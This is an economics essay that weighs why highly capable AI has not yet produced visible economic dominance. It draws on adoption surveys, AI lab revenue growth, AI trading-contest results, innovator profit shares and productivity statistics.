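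*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about how much firms use AI. Working with central banks, the researchers surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI. The Census figure is much lower partly because it includes many tiny businesses, and Yotzov and colleagues note that published estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only an hour and a half. Over 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

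Sceptics often cite that last result, but at this level of use, AI could be very good and still have no visible effect. If it doubles an executive's speed during the hour and a half, it saves another hour and a half, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. One large order can easily change sales per employee by more than that. The question also covered three years, and for most of that time the models were far weaker than those of late 2025. So the survey is weak evidence about how useful AI is per hour, but better evidence that executives hadn't found enough uses for AI to fill many hours, which does need explaining.

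The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. Even that is less than 1% a year, which would matter for public finances but is nowhere near an industrial revolution. Executives know their own firms well, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2028, and the Census figures suggest that firms have recently underestimated how much they would adopt AI.

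Jobs have hardly changed either. In the Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI hadn't affected their number of employees in the previous six months, as Tabarrok notes, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Economists at Goldman Sachs think large AI layoffs are merely delayed, and expect firms to keep hiring and firing little for another year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, contrasts this with the view of sceptics who say bosses keep people around for reasons that have little to do with output. If those sceptics are right, a firm could adopt AI widely with little change visible from the outside.

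### The skilled immigrant

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI isn't creating much value outside coding because the models can't do the work. He calls the alternative explanation, that technology takes a long time to spread, "cope", slang for a comforting excuse.

His main argument comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, who asked how skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants manage to fit into an economy at once if new things take so long to integrate. With Patel's additions, the argument goes like this:

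1. A skilled and enterprising immigrant can be doing useful work within months, and nobody has to rebuild the economy first.
2. This is possible because the newcomer does most of the adapting. Such a person learns how the firm works, asks questions and finds ways to be useful.
3. An AI that could do what these people do could also do the adapting.
4. It would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. Employers also can't easily tell a good applicant from a bad one, but they could start another copy of a model they had already tested.
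5. Employers would therefore adopt it at least as quickly as they hire people, and would spend trillions of dollars a year on it.
6. They spend far less than that.

So no such AI is on sale.

This is a good argument, mainly because of step 2. In David's factories, the owners and engineers had to do all the adapting because an electric motor can't redesign the building around itself, whereas a new employee can learn how the office works. The length of the adoption lag therefore depends on what the technology can do, and a defender can't assume that a machine that is supposed to be as capable as a person will take as long to adopt as electric motors did.

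Patel gives an example of what is missing. A biologist told him that part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel agrees, but points out that it wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. People are valuable because they learn hundreds of such tasks on the job. A firm that needs a year of engineering work before AI is useful to it looks like a slow adopter from the outside, but a system that learned as people do wouldn't need most of that year.

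The argument doesn't apply to weaker claims about AI's capability. An AI that relies on people to find and specify its tasks is closer to the motor than to the immigrant, and years of delay would be normal. The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, defines as something that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills. Byrnes says plainly that it doesn't exist yet. A commenter on the Alignment Forum replied that economists don't misunderstand such a system, but just don't expect AI to have those abilities. Byrnes didn't object to economists who say that, and was criticizing those who never consider the possibility. So Byrnes and the economists who predict slow adoption may disagree more about what kind of AI is coming than about adoption.

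Step 5 is weaker than it looks. Immigrants do face delays, and a foreign doctor may spend years getting a licence. More importantly, they join firms a few at a time, and those firms already know how to manage people. One new colleague changes little, but a company that gave half its jobs to AI would have to work out who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took a long time to complete that kind of reorganisation.

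Even slow adoption might show up in AI companies' revenue, though. Suppose that office workers earn $30 trillion a year worldwide, which fits Patel's "10s of trillions", and that AI took over 1% of their work each year, about the rate at which a country with high immigration adds people. AI companies would earn $300 billion from this in the first year if employers paid them the full wage, but only $30 billion if competition pushed the price down to a tenth of the wage. The smaller amount would be easy to miss among their other sales. The absence of trillions in AI revenue is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't replaced most office workers, but weaker evidence about whether it recently became able to.

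### What slows down a willing buyer

When Patel put the argument to Amodei in February 2026, Amodei answered that the delay is real and isn't only due to the limits of the models. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which a programmer at a large company can install as easily as one working alone and has just as much use for. Yet individual developers and young start-ups adopt such products many months before, say, a large food company. The large company has to put the product through legal, security and compliance reviews. Its leaders then have to understand why they should spend $50 million on it, and explain to their managers how 3,000 developers will get it.

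This comparison is the most useful evidence that delay is more than an excuse, because both kinds of buyer get the same model. If one adopts it months later than the other, the model's limits can't be the reason. Amodei sells the product and has an interest in blaming the customers, but anyone who has worked in a large company will probably recognise the description. The comparison supports a delay of months, or perhaps a year or two, but not the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

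Amodei rejects their view as well. He told Patel that the models' capabilities and their spread through the economy are both growing exponentially and fast, with the spread some way behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He pointed to medicine for the slowest cases. It took about a year and a half to get COVID vaccines to everyone, and polio still survives in a few remote places decades after the vaccine, despite great efforts to eradicate it.

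Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI at work, describes another obstacle to adoption in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025). Much of the knowledge a company relies on is *tacit*, meaning that people use it but nobody has written it down. Mollick cites research by Ruthanne Huising on teams that mapped in detail how their own companies worked. The teams found that nobody had designed the whole system and that much of it ran on informal habits and workarounds. A company can't hand such work to an AI by giving it the manual, because the manual doesn't describe how people actually do the work.

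This may help explain why programming came first. Patel suggested to Amodei that coding agents do well because a program's code serves as a written memory of the project. An agent that reads it picks up much of what a new programmer would take months to learn. Few other jobs have a record like this. Patel's own video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and he said he couldn't teach a model in the same way. Amodei thought a future model could do the job by studying past interviews, the history of edits and what people say online, and guessed that this was one to three years away.

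Someone who claims that AI can already replace remote workers can't easily blame tacit knowledge for slow adoption, because new employees also start without that knowledge and usually manage. If AI can't, Patel is right to call this a missing capability. Mollick leaves open whether messy, undocumented processes will matter for long, since AI trained to produce good results might learn to work within a company without anyone first documenting how it operates.

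Delay is also a better excuse for existing firms than for new ones. A company founded this year has no old equipment or routines to replace, so it can arrange its work around AI from the first day, as new factories did with electric motors. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms. If AI could do most office work, some of these new firms should be taking business from slower rivals after a few years, however long the rivals' security reviews last. New firms would still need customers, and many of those customers are the same slow companies. But the longer a strong capability has been on sale, the less the habits of old firms can explain the lack of a dominant success.

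Amodei accepts that a country of geniuses would be obvious, and he told Patel that he didn't believe AI was basically at AGI. He therefore uses delay to explain why revenue will trail a future system, not to argue that such a system already exists unnoticed.

### The gap between AI revenue and wages

Patel wrote in December 2025 that if AI were as capable as human office workers, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on it. He said the AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", meaning too low by a factor of 10,000.

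The figure of 10,000 was too high. If office workers earn $30 trillion, a gap of 10,000 implies AI revenue of $3 billion. Anthropic alone had $9 billion to $10 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, according to Amodei, and Sam Altman had said in November that OpenAI would finish the year above $20 billion. Together that is about $30 billion, so the gap was about 1,000. With $30 billion in revenue, a gap of 10,000 would require office workers to earn $300 trillion, more than twice the output of the world economy.

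Actual sales for the year were lower than the annualized figures because both companies were growing fast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as nearly $4.6 billion. Even if OpenAI had earned nothing, the gap would be a factor of about 6,500, still short of Patel's figure. His mistake doesn't ruin the argument, since a factor of 1,000 is also enormous, but it does affect how long the gap will take to close.

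The gap then shrank quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

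| Date | Combined annualized revenue | $30 trillion divided by revenue | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about $30 billion | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| July 2026 | $100 billion | 300 | 2.5 |
| November 2026 | about $131 billion | 229 | 2.4 |

Patel had also predicted that AI models would start earning hundreds of billions by 2030, after they became significantly better at learning on the job. Combined revenue is already well on the way to that level, with more than three years left. By his measure, the models have become useful faster than he expected.

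But the speed of this growth also weakens one defense of AI's capability, that the successes are missing because businesses need decades to adopt anything. Annualized revenue more than quadrupled in about eleven months, so companies can start paying for AI quickly when they want it. The rise fits better with Patel's view that firms buy what works, combined with Amodei's point that the largest firms take some months longer.

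How long would it take to reach $30 trillion? If revenue starts at $100 billion and multiplies by *g* every year, the number of years is

log(30,000 / 100) / log(g)

with both amounts in billions of dollars. At threefold growth this gives 5.2 years, and at tenfold growth 2.5. Counting from July 2026, AI revenue would match the assumed wages in the autumn of 2031 or around the beginning of 2029.

Neither date is a forecast. The tenfold rate comes from Anthropic alone, whose revenue, by Amodei's account, grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He said this obviously couldn't go on forever and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. It hasn't so far. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports $17 billion for the third quarter, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of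 a year earlier. But Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan notes.

Threefold growth isn't a safe lower estimate either. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but its annualized figure was then flat for two months, and its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections. The two companies' combined figure rose by about 31% from July to November. At that rate it would a little more than double in a year, and would take almost seven years to reach $30 trillion. Four months of data from two companies is a small sample, so the slower rate is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that past growth will continue at the same rate.

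The $30 trillion target is also doubtful. It is about a quarter of what the world produces in a year, and no seller could collect that much without huge changes in the rest of the economy. Employers would also replace people with AI mainly to save money. If they paid a tenth of the wage, complete replacement would bring in $3 trillion, and the time needed to reach the target would fall to 3.1 years at threefold annual growth and 1.5 years at tenfold. Growth could also speed up suddenly if models became able to do whole jobs, because employers would then pay for AI from their wage budgets as well as their software budgets.

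Revenue growth is also a poor test of Amodei's own view. He thinks even a country of geniuses would increase revenue by at most perhaps three to ten times a year. Revenue in 2026 grew within that range, although by his account no such system existed when the year began. If adoption limits growth this much regardless of the product's quality, geniuses and very good coding tools could produce the same sales figures, and people would have to test the systems to tell which they have. Patel thinks sales would respond to a human-like AI almost at once, which would make the absence of trillions in revenue much stronger evidence about capability.

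### What forecasters expected

Whether delay is an excuse also depends on when people brought it up. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, reviewed 18 months of predictions by several groups. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

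Revenue followed the same pattern. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. In *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast timeline, the largest AI company has $38 billion in revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic actually had around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year now looks too high, unless revenue rises exceptionally fast in December.

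Todd wasn't a neutral judge, since many readers had accused that earlier article of falling for hype. Some other forecasts were also more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The big surprises in mathematics came in 2026.

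The forecast most relevant to premise 2 came true. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd had written that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while". So at least some people who expected rapid progress also predicted the delay, which makes it hard to dismiss as an excuse they invented after the results failed to appear.

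"For a while" has no end date, however, so that prediction can't fail. Amodei gives dates that can be checked. He expects a "country of geniuses" in 2026 or 2027, give or take a year or two, and trillions in revenue at most five years after that. If such a system exists by the end of 2027 and AI companies still aren't earning trillions at the end of 2032, the delay will have been longer than his prediction allows.

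## Why a powerful technology need not produce one winner

Even if capable AI exists and firms use it at scale, no firm will dominate unless it keeps enough of the gain. Premise 3 of the sceptic's argument is that one would, but past innovators mostly have not. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created, and that nearly all of the rest went to consumers.

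Nordhaus used figures for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than adding up the profits of individual inventors. When a new technology lowers costs, prices may fall by the same amount, which gives customers the whole gain, or by less, which leaves businesses with extra profit. From the way profits moved with productivity, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain. He judged that an innovator's profit from an innovation then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy it.

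To see how 7% becomes about 2%, take an innovation worth $1 a year to society forever. If people discount future gains at a rate *r*, its total value is 1/r. The innovator's profit starts at $0.07 and shrinks by 20% a year, so its total value is 0.07/(r + 0.2). Dividing the second amount by the first gives the innovator's share:

0.07 × r / (r + 0.2)

A discount rate of 9%, for example, gives 2.2%.

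The result depends heavily on the assumption that profits fade by 20% a year, which is partly a judgment. If they faded by only 5% a year, the share would be 4.5%. The data also end in 2001, before the largest internet companies had grown up, and economy-wide profits rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to innovation. Most importantly, the estimate is an average over all technological progress, and some innovators have kept far more. It is a good reason to doubt that the winner keeps the gain by default, but it doesn't rule out an exception. Even 2.2% would be $220 billion a year if AI produced $10 trillion of value annually, though several companies might have to share it.

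### How the gain gets away

Suppose two bookkeeping firms each have half of a market, and both charge $100 for a set of monthly accounts that costs them $90 to prepare. One of them rents an AI model that cuts its cost to $50, and lowers its price to $80. Its rival can't match that price without losing money, and 5% of the rival's remaining customers switch every month. If the rival rents the same model after three months, the first firm ends up with 57% of the market. If the rival can't get the model for five years, the first firm ends up with 98%. The model is equally good in both cases, so the difference in market share comes from how long the first firm is the only one using it.

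Once both firms have the model, they can keep undercutting each other until the price is about $60, which covers the new cost and the old $10 profit. Customers then get the entire $40 saving on each set of accounts, and the firms earn no more per customer than they did before AI. Competition is rarely this thorough, but even if the price stopped falling at $70, both firms would be richer and neither would dominate the other.

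In some markets people compete for a fixed prize, so a tool that improves everyone equally doesn't change anyone's share. Suppose ten equally good traders compete for $1 million a year of profit from mispriced stocks, and each trader's share is proportional to skill. Each gets $100,000. If one trader doubles their skill with AI, that trader's share rises to 2/11, or about $182,000. If all ten do, each gets 2/20, which is $100,000 again, minus whatever the AI costs. A trader who then gave up AI would fall to 1/19, or about $53,000, so they all have a reason to keep using it. Customers gain much less here than in bookkeeping, although stock prices may become a little more accurate.

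### AI systems as traders

Trading still looks like a good place to find a dominant success, because a trader needs no customers and a working strategy pays quickly. A system much better than everyone else's could make its owner very rich. Several groups have given AI models real or simulated money to trade with.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, six models traded cryptocurrencies for a little over two weeks, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four lost money. ChatGPT lost 63%. A later round used American technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models each played four two-week contests with $10,000 per contest. They lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. One problem was that some models traded far too much. Under the same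 instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418.

In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, ten models traded currencies, metals and a stock index on live data for six weeks from April 2026. Qwen did best, gaining 9.9%, and DeepSeek did worst, losing 15.1%. The models that did best on the school's reasoning tests didn't necessarily do best at trading.

When many models compete, at least one will usually make money. The blog Flat Circle compared 11 such contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. If eight models each had an independent 50% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so 99.6% of the time.

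Two benchmarks from October 2025 were more favourable. In *StockBench*, most models did better over four months than buying and holding the same stocks, though that strategy returned only 0.4%. *When Agents Trade* also found that agents often beat buying and holding in live markets. But one of its agents gained 22% on Tesla shares when it used one model and lost 39% when it used another, so some of the gains may reflect luck.

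Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to separate luck from skill. He tested six models in 91 runs across three periods of the American stock market: the bear market of 2022, the crash and rebound of 2020, and most of 2026. For each run he worked out how much of the return came from holding the market or certain kinds of stock, such as growth stocks. The rest, called *alpha*, is the part that might reflect skill at picking stocks.

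No run had a significant alpha. That alone shows little, because a single year is so noisy that only an edge of about 14% a year would have been significant, and an excellent human investor would usually fail the same test. The average alpha over all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The models' trades also did no better than the same trades with each stock swapped for a random one from the same industry on the same day. In the crash of 2020, the models held 69% of their money in stocks at the peak and 14% at the bottom. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had bought back only some of what they sold.

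Wang also shows how easily a test can overstate an AI trader's skill. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves because it had memorized them. In another test, a simple rule for trading on company news earned 0.32% per trade when each headline was matched with that day's closing price, but many of the headlines had come out in the evening, after the close. When the rule could act only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade.

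So in the public evidence, models left alone with ordinary data have no reliable edge. The third mechanism explains part of this, since professional traders can read the news with the same models. But losing a third of the money in two weeks or selling at the bottom of a crash is bad trading, which rivals' tools don't explain. These results count against the claim that the tested models could replace a good fund manager unaided. They are weaker evidence against the best systems of December 2026, because Wang's models were small to mid-size and Alpha Arena used models from before May.

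Results from investment funds might be more informative, but they are harder to get. One firm, Intelligent Alpha, runs a fund in which language models drive the decisions. According to ThinkAdvisor, big financial firms such as JPMorgan use AI in nearly everything except trading real money, where they keep a person in charge. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge. But he warned that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while." A trader who publishes a working strategy invites others to copy it until it stops working. The absence of a famous AI trader is therefore weaker evidence than the losses in the contests, but it still counts for something, because enormous profits are hard to hide for long. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies kept its methods secret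 for decades, but people in finance knew it was making a lot of money.

### How much the AI companies keep

The companies that build the models might dominate even if their customers can't. Whether they do depends on how far ahead the leader is. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the leading models are nearly interchangeable. (Akash Kapur is not Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan.) At least three companies have stayed at the front, they use similar methods at similar cost, and customers can easily switch between them. Economic theory predicts that firms selling the same product under such conditions will cut prices until each unit sells for what it costs to produce. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate the profit.

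Rankings mostly support the view that nobody is far ahead. On Arena, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google's Gemini 4 models were first and second overall there in mid-November 2026, while Anthropic still led the ranking for agents, according to 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The best Chinese model came 12th in the ranking for building web pages. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leaders.

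The models are not interchangeable for the hardest work, though. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The freelancer in the earlier example would finish about 46% more projects with Fable 5.2, but only about 12% more with GPT-6 Astra. Many people would pay a lot extra for that difference. However, OpenAI released a new model within weeks, so Anthropic may not be able to charge extra for long.

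The value customers get beyond what they pay, which economists call *consumer surplus*, is harder to measure, because a person who would have paid $100 for something and got it free leaves no record of the $100. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it in 2025 by offering people money to give up generative AI for a month. Users wanted an average of about $98. Across some 82 million American users, that is roughly $97 billion a year, compared with about $7 billion that the main AI companies earned from these products in the US in 2024. The sellers therefore collected about 7% of the combined value, before paying any of their costs. People are bad at putting a price on things they have never had to buy, so the $97 billion could easily be off by a factor of two. If the true figure were half as large, the sellers' share would still be only about 13%. The estimate also covers consumers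 in 2024, while most of the recent growth in revenue has come from businesses.

Anthropic, a leading AI company, had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Nolan reports these figures in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), from the accounts Anthropic published that October when it filed to sell shares to the public. The loss is one of the largest that any company has recorded in half a year, but it does not necessarily mean that Anthropic spends six dollars for every dollar it earns.

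Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss doesn't count against claims about AI's capability. An accounting charge makes up $72.4 billion of it. Anthropic had borrowed money with convertible notes, which the lenders can exchange for shares. When the company became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Most of the loss therefore reflects investors' growing enthusiasm for the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. That is a bit generous, since Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million, or about 4% of revenue.

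Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, the company would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Much of the remaining spending went to computing power, some of which Anthropic had to buy at short notice and at high prices. Price cuts and discounts also cost it about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. That looks like the start of the price competition that theory predicts, but it is still small next to the $5.4 billion growth in revenue.

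Narayanan and Kapur expect prices to fall much further once supply catches up with demand. They looked at six industries that needed enormous investment, including railways, electricity and airlines, and found that the companies that built the capacity rarely kept the value it created. Airlines, for example, changed the world economy but typically keep 2–4% of their sales as profit. The two partial exceptions were cloud computing companies, which made it expensive for customers to leave, and the chipmaker TSMC, which came close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips. But their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks the profits of railways and telephone companies were held down mainly by regulation, not competition.

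Their calculation of what the industry needs to earn is less convincing. They assume that AI companies have to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years from a net margin of 5%, which would require $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. But companies normally calculate net margin after subtracting a share of their data centres' cost each year. Recovering the investment from that margin counts the same cost twice, so the revenue required should be far lower.

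Investors seem to expect Anthropic to earn large profits. Its shares opened 34% above the offer price on their first day of trading, November 19, briefly giving the company a value of more than $2 trillion, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a mature company is worth 25 times its yearly profit, Anthropic would have to earn about $80 billion a year to justify that value. It could earn that much and still have several strong competitors.

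### "If it is so good, why sell it?"

Some critics think that AI companies' business model shows their models are less capable than claimed. If a model could do any office job, they argue, its maker could use it to run better insurance companies and law firms than anyone else, so it would be strange to rent it out for a few dollars at a time.

The owner of a shopping centre faces a similar choice and usually rents out the units. The tenants know how to sell shoes or coffee, and the landlord collects rent from all of them. Suppose an AI lab would earn 10 units in any one industry by keeping its model to itself, and 1 unit by renting the model to the firms there. If the lab had enough people to enter five industries but could rent to firms in 500, it would earn 50 units by keeping the model and 500 by renting it out.

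A short lead is another reason for a lab to sell access to its model. If rivals will have an equally good model in nine months, a lab that needs two years to get an insurance licence and find customers will have no advantage left when it opens. Selling access brings in money immediately, which the lab needs to train its next model.

A sceptic could reply that many defenders rely too heavily on the landlord comparison, which would be a fair objection to the stronger claims about AI. The comparison assumes that a lab is short of people who can run businesses. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, plainly too few to run 500 industries, but an AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could supply the managers as well as the clerks. Getting licences and customers would still take time, but a lab that said it had such a system and kept only renting it out would need to explain why. If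 an AI does week-long tasks with a person checking the results, we should expect the lab to rent it out.

Trading is an exception even for weaker systems, because a trading strategy loses value as more people use it. If a price gap of 0.5% appears on $200 million of trades a year, one trader who spots it can make $1 million. Once that trader sells the method to others, they compete for the same trades and the gap closes. So a lab with a model that could beat the market would do better to use it quietly than to sell it.

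Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that labs may soon stop selling their best models in other fields too. In this account, a lab with a long lead should sell access at a high price, because customers have nowhere else to go. If several labs are tied, their models earn little, so they should compete with products built on them. A lab with a narrow lead, as the article says OpenAI and Anthropic have, may do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build products that rivals can't match with older ones. That lab would lose much of the revenue it gets from selling access. Sam Altman rejected the idea, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

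Labs already hold some models back. Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic produced the Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when nobody outside the companies could use them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, mostly ones responsible for important software, because it was so good at finding security flaws. These cases show that a lab can have a considerably better model than its customers for a while, but neither is good evidence of hoarding for profit. OpenAI had not had time to test its model for release, and Anthropic's stated reason was safety.

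The move into products is further along. Narayanan and Kapur say labs are moving "up the stack", from selling a model's output to selling products built on it. OpenAI already earns more from ChatGPT than from selling access to its models, and Anthropic sells a coding agent to the same kinds of customers who build coding agents with its models. The most ambitious step is a digital worker such as Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026 and which works inside a company's teams as a colleague would. Over time it would pick up the unwritten knowledge that Mollick described, and the company might then find it very hard to replace.

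A seller can charge more when its customers would have to spend a lot to switch. If a firm would have to spend $1 million to move to another AI provider, and compares prices over five years, its current provider can charge up to $200,000 a year more than a rival before the firm has a reason to leave. Like the AI labs, Microsoft and Google recognize this. They already sell most offices their everyday software and can add AI to it at little visible cost, so a lab that moves into products would still face strong competitors, though different ones.

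### When one user would keep the gain

Premise 3 is therefore doubtful at present, even if AI is highly capable. Because several companies offer similar models, a probability of about 0.1 for the capture link seems more realistic than the 0.8 in the earlier table. At 0.1, the lack of a dominant success hardly counts against the capability claim. Someone who thinks the leading company is further ahead than it looks might choose a number in between.

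The premise would be much safer if one company had a lead of several years, as with the bookkeeping firm that reached 98%. A lab could get there if its models became good enough at AI research to speed up their own improvement, so that a lead of six months grew instead of closing. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that this is the core of its business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. (If the lead became large enough, the worry would be about power more than profit.)

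Secrecy can also protect a lead, most obviously in trading. A firm that hides its methods is more likely to keep the gains, but outsiders are also less likely to see its success. The lack of a visible winner is therefore weaker evidence against AI's capability than it would be if such successes were easy to see.

A short lead is enough if being first locks everyone else out, and drugs are the clearest case. Suppose a lab had a model that could reliably design good medicines, six months before anyone else did. In that time it could file patents on hundreds of them, and the patents would last about 20 years, long after every rival had an equally good model. The drugs would still need years of trials, so the money would arrive late. But if a lab really had such a model and sold access to it before filing any patents, saying that its business is renting out models would be a poor explanation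 for that choice.

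## Whether a success would be seen and credited to AI

A firm that trades with a secret AI system could grow very rich while outsiders credit its clever staff. Premise 4 of the sceptic's argument is that people would see a dominant success and credit AI for it. But a benefit may not show up in the statistics, or people may see a change and disagree about what caused it.

### What the statistics show

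In the US Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effects on employment so far look small and somewhat mixed, and that its effects on productivity across the economy also look small. Most of the recent rise in American productivity growth came before generative AI spread, so it probably has other causes. The researchers did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it provides little evidence about models released since. They did find that AI has helped raise inflation, because data centres' demand for memory chips and other parts has pushed up prices.

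Productivity in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is respectable, but digital technology nearly doubled the growth rate in the late 1990s, to 2.5%, according to an opinion piece in the Gulf Times.

One good quarter of productivity growth is weak evidence about AI. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualized rate, which is what growth would be if that quarter's pace lasted all year. Productivity actually rose about 0.9% over those three months. For the whole year to come out at 2.1%, the other three quarters must have averaged an annualized rate of only about 1.6%.

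The information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, looks more promising. Its output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's growth was about six percentage points above its annual average of 7.68% since 2010.

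The sector employs only 1.8% of American workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. Six extra points of growth in 7% of the economy add about 0.4 points to the total. That would be a substantial effect if AI caused all of it. But the sector includes data centres, which have a lot of expensive equipment and very few workers, so building more of them raises output per worker even if no employee uses AI to work faster. The St. Louis Fed calls early AI gains in the sector possible, which seems about right.

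Furman's estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) show how easily people can confuse spending on AI with benefits from using it. By the third quarter of 2026, American spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that about three-quarters of this went on imports, which don't add to American GDP, and feeds the rest into an economic model that the Federal Reserve uses. Furman estimates that the buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3%, and by about 0.6% when combined with the accompanying stock market boom, which made people richer and more willing to spend.

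Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it, so this 0.6% is hardly evidence about what AI can do. Furman left any productivity gains from AI out of the calculation. He thinks you can see small signs of them "if you squint", but calls them "debatable and not large".

### How big an effect would have to be

Large productivity gains in a few kinds of work can barely show in national figures. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). If such uses took up 2% of all working time, a 30% gain in them would raise total output by about 0.6%.

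An effect that small is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose that productivity would grow by an average of 1.5% a year without AI, and that unrelated events such as recessions and oil prices make the yearly figure vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If AI adds *d* points a year, the average over *n* years will stand out from the old trend by two standard errors once

n = (2 / d)²

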